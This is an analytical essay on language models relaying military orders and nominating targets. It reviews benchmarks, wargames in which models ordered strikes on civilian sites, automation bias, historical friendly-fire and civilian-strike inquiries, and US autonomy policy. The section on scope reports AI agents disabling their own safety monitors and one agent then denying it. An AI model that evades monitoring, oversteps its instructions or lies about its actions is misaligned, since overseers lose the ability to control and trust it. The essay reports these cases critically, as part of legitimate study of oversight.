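*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that language models make repeated, clustered errors of this sort. It collects 136 questions that are easy for people and adds three close variants of each, changing names, layout or the order of clauses but not the logic. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 prompts six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98%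 of the time on a single try. On the strictest score, which is the chance of getting all sixteen answers right when each of a question's four versions is asked four times, those five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them got 80.5%.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are purely random, it would answer the same question correctly sixteen times in a row only about 61% of the time. The real scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in particular questions, which a model tends to get wrong repeatedly. Testers have a fair chance of finding recurring errors, but a designer who runs each order through the same model twice and treats agreement as proof will miss many of the errors that matter.

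Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard for models by keeping a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is less of a concern for a model that receives a typed order than for one that has to read a map. On the 136 original questions, a single person without tools was right 90.8% of the time, so a staff officer taking down an order is not a perfect standard of comparison either.

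Scores vary widely between models. In a comparison of twelve models that included cheaper, faster ones, the lowest strict score was 18.6%. According to the Orchestrator guidance, the software may eventually have to run in the field with no connection to a data center. That would favor smaller models, which may score closer to the lowest result than the highest.

The public has learned much less from tests on actual vehicles. The company Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators. According to NextGenDefense, Scout AI, the startup whose drone blew up a truck, sells an orchestrator that checks a mission plan before assigning vehicles and then adjusts their tasks during the mission. Demonstrations like these show that such a system can work, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails, since a company chooses what to demonstrate.

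### When the model has to choose

Two experiments are relevant to what a model does when an order leaves it discretion. Both put models that are now well out of date in charge of imaginary countries, which is very different from relaying a commander's orders.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military bases, dual-use sites such as railway stations, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama in 66.7%. The estimated harm also tended to grow as a crisis went on. Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use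 target a casualty figure based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These rates make the models' individual decisions sound worse than they were. Each run contains 252 choices, because six countries each take three actions on each of 14 turns. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes a run, or about 1.4% of its choices, and Gemini averaged 0.90, or about 0.4%. A short test can easily miss a fault that appears once in several hundred decisions, but the fault is quite likely to appear in a long campaign.

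Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for the military would behave. Leaving "refugee camp" off the menu, as any sensible designer arguably would, does not prevent a model that sends coordinates to a drone from targeting one.

A few words in a model's instructions can greatly change how it behaves. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt an earlier wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing eight countries for 14 days. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for actions such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. They then changed the instructions or the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and ran each version ten times.

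| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes down how to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear strikes no longer occurred in any run. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can make changes like these for free.

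The result supports that up to a point. It comes from one small model, in a game that did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that never fights scores very well. Escalation also fell without disappearing. The average score on the last day was still 6.5, down from 11.1. The model was sensitive to small changes in its instructions, since adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 cut escalation by more than half. Someone in an office will write the standing instructions for an orchestrator, and a commander who has never read them may not realize how much they affect what happens to her orders.

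### Keeping to the scope of an order

An agent can also understand a task and then do more than anyone meant. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working on internal coding jobs had weakened its safety monitoring, and that one of them then denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off the security alerts, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. The agent acted as though an instruction about chat messages also covered alarms.

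In the launcher example, the equivalent would be an agent that took "strike the launchers" as permission to attack the radar protecting them, because the drones can't get through otherwise. A keen lieutenant might reason the same way, but he would probably ask first. If he didn't, his commander could ask him afterward and expect a reasonably honest answer. After an agent has given a false account of its actions, investigators need a record that the agent didn't write.

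All of this assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the system, but an enemy may be able to plant false or manipulative material in what a model reads.

### What stricter formats can fix

Designers can limit a model to a short list of commands, each with required fields, and have it ask about anything that doesn't fit, rather than let it turn free speech directly into an attack. The idea is not new. Strachan describes Army research that used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wanted from a robot, and university projects such as Word2Wave that convert plain instructions into structured plans for underwater vehicles.

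Suppose that the only attack command available requires numbered targets that an officer has already designated. The software can't accept "the launchers", so it asks which ones, and the commander answers "one, two and three". It then asks what counts as moving, suggesting "more than 50 metres from the present position", and asks for a time and a distance from the village. After perhaps half a minute, every row of the table above has only one reading, and the commander has still given the whole order by talking. However, the order took longer to give and excludes the fourth launcher, which would now need a new order.

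Ordinary rule-based software can then test the commands against fixed limits. It would reject swapped coordinates that fall outside the operating area, or an attack task that never expires. A read-back drawn on the map from the tool calls would show the commander at once that the drones were heading for the mouth of the river. If measures like these raised the reliability of each of the six steps from 99% to 99.9%, about one order in 170 would go wrong instead of one in 17.

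Some errors would get through all of this. If there are two villages and the model draws its boundary around the wrong one, the map will still look correct. Omissions are harder to notice than other mistakes, because a restriction that the model has dropped doesn't appear on the screen. A compulsory field for restrictions helps, but it has to accept "none" as an answer, so a restriction could still be missed.

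Nor can any check on the translation help if the three launchers are decoys, or trucks with pipes on the back.

Changes after midnight are the hardest to deal with. The commander can approve exact conditions, and the drones can follow them exactly, even though the situation she had in mind no longer exists. A launcher that drives off at three in the morning with a family's car close behind it still meets the conditions, because it has moved more than 50 metres, before the deadline and well away from the village. A human subordinate who saw the car would probably call her. The software will call her only if someone made a civilian car a reason to stop, either at midnight or when designing the software, and if a drone's camera can recognize one in the dark.

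## Does the person who approves a target really decide?

Officers approved attacks based on computer recommendations long before language models existed. In some of the worst mistakes, the equipment worked much as its makers intended, and a person had the chance to stop the attack. The inquiries that followed help us judge how well human approval guards against mistaken attacks, even when nobody has misheard the order.

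### The Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members in the room where the captain ran the battle were calling out that it was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. Near the end, one of them reported it at 7,800 feet and falling, when the computer showed it at about 12,000 feet and still climbing.

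The error seems to have begun when a sailor picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment set to Bandar Abbas, so the code probably came from a military plane on the ground there. Fogarty's team concluded that some of the crew then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, a process it called "scenario fulfillment".

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the gunboat fight. The large screens in front of him showed the positions of aircraft but not their altitudes. To tell whether a plane was climbing, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. One officer warned that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The commander of the *Sides*, a nearby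 frigate, was tracking the same plane and had judged that it was not a threat.

The computer correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but Rogers trusted the people who were misreading it, so the mistake was not too much trust in a computer. Software that announced "climbing" in plain words might have saved the airliner.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot air defense system made nearly the opposite mistake. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

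The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

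The board found that the computer's criteria for such a missile were very broad, and that nobody had tailored them to the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked wider information about who was in the air. Their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course, but waiting could have killed them if the plane had been a missile.

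On April 2, 2003, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so the commander had in effect approved an attack without deciding to make one.

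A Defense Science Board task force, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot's designers had in mind, and the system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war. But the task force pointed out that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

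### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. An inquiry can only infer this bias after the event, but psychologists can measure it by giving people machine output that the experimenters know is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students perform a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. So the aid led students both to overlook events it didn't point out and to take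 wrong actions it recommended.

The largest study in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft. They then received a suggestion, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance on the suggestion also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the researchers had made the adviser sound.

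The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the results may not carry over to officers. If they do, a short introductory course could make things worse by moving officers from distrust to overconfidence.

Neither experiment tested advice from a language model, which comes with well-written reasons. Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied such advice in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). People who read models' answers to quiz questions consistently overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers made the wording reflect how confident the model was.

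In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Errors could therefore be harder to notice in a model that writes more smoothly, because its explanations would contain fewer contradictions.

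Expertise only partly protects people against bad advice from a machine. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who got unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and they had been taught that such models make mistakes.

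Current models are much better than the ones in these studies, so an approver would see fewer errors. But people are bad at spotting things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If officers missed bad target nominations at the same rates, they would approve 35 bad ones when half of 1,000 nominations were wrong, and three when only ten were. Far fewer bad nominations would be approved with the better model, but the officer would catch only 70% of its errors, compared with 93% for the worse one.

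### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 reported that Israeli officers had used Lavender's scores to find suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that the army had adopted its lists widely after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. One officer recalled spending around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. According to Just Security, such reporting indicates that operators often treated the recommendations as though a person had made the decision.

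One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than 1,500 shifts. If 10% of the whole list were wrong, some 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, and checking each person's sex would catch the women among them but hardly any of the men.

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

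Outside reporting has since supported part of the account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023, let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, close to the limits Abraham's sources had described. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack. The 20-second checks and the 10% error rate still come only from the officers' accounts. The officers are fairly credible because they had inside knowledge and described their own conduct unfavorably, but no outside body has published an audit of the system.

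### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons, not stray ones, had struck the school, so the mistake was probably in the choice of target.

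In the first leaks, which Gizmodo relayed from The New York Times, officials thought AI was an "unlikely" cause of the school strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school as a target and passed the label to CENTCOM. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the label.

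In September, American news reports gave more detail about the Pentagon investigators' findings, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Some CENTCOM staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, Maven's maker, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

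The March and September accounts are compatible. A database entry can be wrong even if AI didn't cause the error, and people can fail to check it because they think software already has. The students in Skitka's study made the same kind of error when they missed an event because the aid did not alert them to it.

| Question about Minab | What public reporting supports | What nobody has disclosed |
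|---|---|---|
| Did AI classify the site as military? | Probably not, since the classification was years old | How it survived until the strike |
| Did Maven play a part? | Officials say that some staff relied on it too much | What it displayed about this site |
| Did a language model play a part? | Claude was in Maven at the time | Whether it suggested, ranked or summarized this target |
| Did anyone check the target? | Nobody caught the error in time | Who approved it, with what images and for how long |

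The Decoder repeats an earlier report that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it is unclear from that figure whether the school was one of them.

The Pentagon could answer most of these questions. Soon after the strike, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target, according to Common Dreams. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had not directly accepted blame or released its investigation. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. By early December there was still no sign that it had been released.

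The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on the wider problem on September 16. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough, because AI shortens the time a person has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not settle what had happened at Minab. The fuller account of the investigators' findings appeared three days later.

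Minab doesn't fit the witnesses' warning especially well, because the school was a fixed site and the military had had about seven years to notice it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. The reported reliance on Maven is some evidence for this. It is still unknown whether the pace of AI-assisted targeting also left officers too little time to look at a current photograph.

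### When the machine chooses the evidence

An officer can carefully read everything on the screen and still make a decision that was largely settled beforehand. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this is unavoidable wherever language-model agents assemble the intelligence. An agent can seek more data without being asked, interpret conflicting reports, break a broad goal into smaller ones, and draw on its memory of earlier decisions. These abilities make it useful, but they also mean that it selects which sensors to rely on and which facts to show before any human sees a target.

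She compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome. In her view, a person in the prosecutor's position who signs off on a strike is "window dressing".

One reply is that commanders have always relied on other people to filter information for them, since generals don't read raw intercepts. Rogers knew about Flight 655 mainly from what his crew told him, and the crew over Kunduz relied on a description that had passed through several people. Human staffs leave things out because they are tired, attached to a theory, or afraid of annoying a superior. A model that searches every report might well leave out less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules, accepts that there is a serious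 case for military AI because software can process information at a scale no human team can match.

Filtering is nothing new, as this reply says, but human staffs have some protections that a single model lacks, because their members have different training, make different mistakes and sometimes argue. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all omit the same kind of fact. Maven already gives staffs what the Pentagon's AI chief calls a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. When everyone relies on the same picture, fewer people are able to notice errors in it.

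Defenders of conversational approval can also reply that a commander can question a language model. She can ask what else the building might be, how old the photograph is, or what evidence points the other way. This is a real advantage over a button or a keyed lock.

But a question only helps if the answer adds new information. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers did ask what the aircraft was doing. Kristen Dotterway argued in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School that he used a track number the computer had since reassigned to a distant American plane, which was descending. If she is right, the answer he received was accurate but described the wrong aircraft.

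Suppose that 5% of the sites on a target list are no longer military, but the model's summary calls all of them a "naval compound" because it draws on the same old record. An officer who reads the summary closely still has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong about each site she approves, since the summary would read the same whether or not the site was still military. Suppose she also has a recent photograph of each site, and the photographs show signs of civilian use at 90% of the wrongly listed sites and 1% of the others. If she rejects every site with such signs, about 1 in 190 of the remaining sites is wrong. Asking the model to explain its summary would not have had this effect, and the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest it might have made her more confident in the mistake.

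Davidovic's argument is therefore convincing where the approver sees only what the agent has selected. She also makes the stronger claim that the usual requirements for human judgment are unachievable with such agents, which she supports with reasoning rather than experiments. But a headquarters could require certain evidence for every target, such as a dated image and a list of nearby civilian buildings, and have ordinary software fetch it without the agent. The prosecutor in her example could likewise have insisted on seeing all the video. Davidovic herself recommends oversight mechanisms that do not pass through a language model.

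### What makes an approval informed

More time would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, since the misleading symbol would probably have changed. More time might not have helped at Minab if officers had spent it rereading the same record. An approver needs enough time to consult a second source and act on what it shows. That may take a few minutes for a fixed building with a current image on file. A few minutes is too long against an incoming missile, so the useful judgment has to come earlier, when someone decides what the system may fire at automatically.

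Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill before Congress that would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defense. Such a rule could have failed at Minab, because the obsolete database entry was itself a non-AI source and would have confirmed the target. The officers lacked recent information that did not derive from that entry.

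CENTCOM has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software is well suited to finding entries that nobody has reviewed for seven years. But officers may again assume it checks more than it does, so they need to know exactly which checks it runs.

Information helps an officer only if the officer can act on it. In September 1983, an early-warning computer reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He had independent grounds to doubt the computer and was willing to contradict it. An approver is less likely to contradict a system if refusing requires a written justification and approving takes only a click.

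It also helps to have colleagues whose job is to look for civilians. The Pentagon created a center for this work, but Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that a watchdog found the wider program was losing staff and some funding and had stopped holding meetings. In May 2025 the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center.

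The number of targets limits how carefully a person can review each one. Lawfare points out that AI increases how many targets one operator can engage and spreads bad data faster. A large headquarters could still review a thousand targets a day carefully. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 333 hours, or 42 officers working eight-hour shifts. The headquarters would have to take those officers from other work and add more whenever the software got faster.

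A military can test whether its approvers are really deciding by putting false target nominations into its exercises, where a mistake hurts nobody. Airport security agencies similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray stream to see whether screeners notice. A false nomination might cite an old record that calls a school a barracks, when a recent photograph one click away shows the school. If an officer approves it, the approval step isn't working.

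## What does United States policy require of the human?

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Most of its requirements apply long before an attack, to the people who design, test and approve a weapon. American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack or ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does one or the other, usually because of the directive. The directive also sets no minimum time for looking at a target and doesn't list the evidence an approver must see.

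### What the directive permits

The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems on November 21, 2012, to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack an unintended target, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The current version dates from January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published on a Pentagon website, reported that the directive's core did not change. Horowitz, whose office handled the rewrite, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

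The Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, counts as autonomous even while a sailor watches it. It is less clear what the United States has fielded beyond such defensive guns. Just Security argues that, on a natural reading, the directive authorizes no fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied having any in use. That reading seems too strong, because the directive includes a procedure for senior officials to approve such weapons. Whether they have used it remains an open question.

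### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule is that a weapon's design must "allow" the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A system that gives an officer the means to study a target can therefore satisfy this rule even if he doesn't use them. A separate rule on conduct requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

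The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon and its surroundings. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense bill, cites a reading by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. She takes the phrase to mean human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A person might assess the area and decide to launch the weapon, which could then operate autonomously.

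There is a good case for a flexible standard, because a rule strict enough for a drone hunting individual soldiers would leave a ship defenceless against a salvo of missiles. But it is hard to show that a system has failed to meet a standard this loose. The commander in the midnight example chose a kind of target, an area and a deadline, and had a military reason for each. One reviewer could call that an appropriate level of judgment for drones over an empty river bank, another could object that she would be asleep during the attack, and the directive gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

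### Testing, controls and lost contact

The engineering requirements are more concrete. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, and testers must look for behavior nobody anticipated. A weapon must complete an attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing.

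The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, including which actions are theirs and which are the system's. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide "clear procedures" for turning its functions on and off. The last requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a stop command could satisfy it even if the same software that planned the attack has to carry the command out.

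Under the 2012 version of the directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact with its operator, it could not choose targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost contact. It lists degraded communications, jamming and software errors among the possible causes of failure, and designers have to reduce failures to an acceptable level. The glossary adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. So a drone that loses its link must stop if it can no longer keep to the intended time and area. Otherwise, it may be able to continue.

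### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check the design, test results, training and legal review, and whether the weapon accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets.

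Four kinds of system are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

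The second and third exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon meant to kill people therefore always needs the review.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. With a waiver, the rules on testing and human judgment still apply, but three people from different offices no longer have to agree that the weapon meets them.

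Congress has tried to monitor the directive through reporting requirements. A law for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and one for 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 defense act also requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the text. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Because of the 30-day window, Congress may not learn of a waiver until after the weapon has been used in combat, and perhaps after a short campaign has ended.

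### Does the directive cover a language model that takes orders?

The Pentagon is "not publicly known" to be using any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Whether a model counts as "within" such a system depends partly on definitions.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, where a weapon system is one or more weapons and the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. If a drone swarm can receive its tasks only through a language model, the model is arguably part of the weapon system, even if it runs in a distant data center. A model that summarizes intelligence reports for a headquarters is harder to count as part of one, because the weapons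 would work without it. Maven falls between the two, since staff can use it to pass a target to a unit that strikes.

If the model does belong to the weapon system, the next issue is who selected the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator" and the 2023 one just to an "operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A language model therefore can't be an operator, and a target that only the model has selected doesn't meet the requirement.

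A plain-language approval can therefore put the same drones in different categories.

| Order | Who identifies the target? | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| "Strike launchers one, two and three", numbered on the screen | The commander | Semi-autonomous |
| "Strike the launchers", after which the model marks three on a map and she confirms them | The commander, when she confirms | Semi-autonomous |
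| "Strike the launchers", after which the model sends three sets of coordinates without showing her | Arguably the model | Disputed |
| "Strike any launcher that moves" | The drone or the model | Autonomous |

The third case is difficult. A defender of the system could say that the commander had three particular launchers in mind and the model only looked up where they were. That is persuasive when the model picks the right launchers, but if it picks one she had never seen, she didn't identify that target in any ordinary sense. The directive classifies a weapon by what it is *intended* to do, so one misreading wouldn't make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous. An attack on the wrong launcher would be an "unintended engagement", which the policy is meant to make rare.

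A weapon system with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review unless another exemption applies. If the Orchestrator accepts any sentence, it will accept "strike any launcher that moves", and it has an autonomous mode if its makers intend it to carry out such orders. It could stay exempt if they limit its attack command to numbered targets that an officer has designated. The directive therefore gives developers a modest incentive to restrict what a commander can order in plain language.

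An autonomous weapon that has passed the review needs another one if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments or targets take it substantially outside the earlier approval. The directive leaves the Pentagon to judge what counts as substantial, including whether replacing the model does. The Pentagon replaced the model in Maven within months, and suppliers release new models several times a year. The three officials would have to conduct reviews often if every replacement counted, but if none did, the military could end up fighting with a model they had never considered. The directive requires tests after software changes whether or not a new review is needed.

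### Should command software count as a weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, argues that the Pentagon should settle the matter by changing its definition of an autonomous weapon system. The existing definition depends on whether a system selects and engages targets, not on what it is made of, but people still apply it to the drone or missile itself. Software that commands drones can already combine sensor feeds and assign targets, and the researchers expect that it will soon decide on strikes without a person. Their definition would therefore cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

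CSIS estimates that in Ukraine a single small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, and that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. On those figures, an army can't use very large numbers of drones without software to coordinate them. The researchers want the United States to build that software quickly, own it, and start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now.

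Their proposal has two versions, and the second is much broader. The formal definition covers software that can both select and engage targets. Elsewhere they would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". Only the second version covers a model that nominates targets and then waits for an officer to decide. It might also cover a program that summarizes intelligence, since an outdated label appears to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. The broader version would cover more of the ways software can cause deaths, but the three senior officials could not seriously review every such program.

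Just Security argues for a smaller revision that would keep the present categories but clarify how tightly a commander must define a "specific target group" and which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps. Scale AI calls this "agentic warfare", and its place in the policy is unclear. Precise categories matter partly because contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

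Both proposals identify the same gap, so they are closer than their titles suggest. The smaller revision looks sufficient for software that directs weapons, because the existing definition is already based on function and the dictionary defines "weapon system" broadly. The under secretary for policy can issue guidance on applying the directive, so the Pentagon could close that part of the gap without rewriting anything. A model that only recommends targets would need a different rule, since broadening the word "weapon" to include it would create confusion elsewhere.

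### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update must help the military adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command", but the memorandum doesn't specify a change to the standard of human judgment.

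United States policy requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed." A person who watches a drone swarm and can press a stop button could meet that standard. The definition does not require a human decision before the weapon fires, and corrective action after a warhead explodes cannot undo the harm to the people it hit.

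The terms for AI suppliers are stricter. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. These terms address the fear behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that a supplier might withhold or alter its model during an operation.

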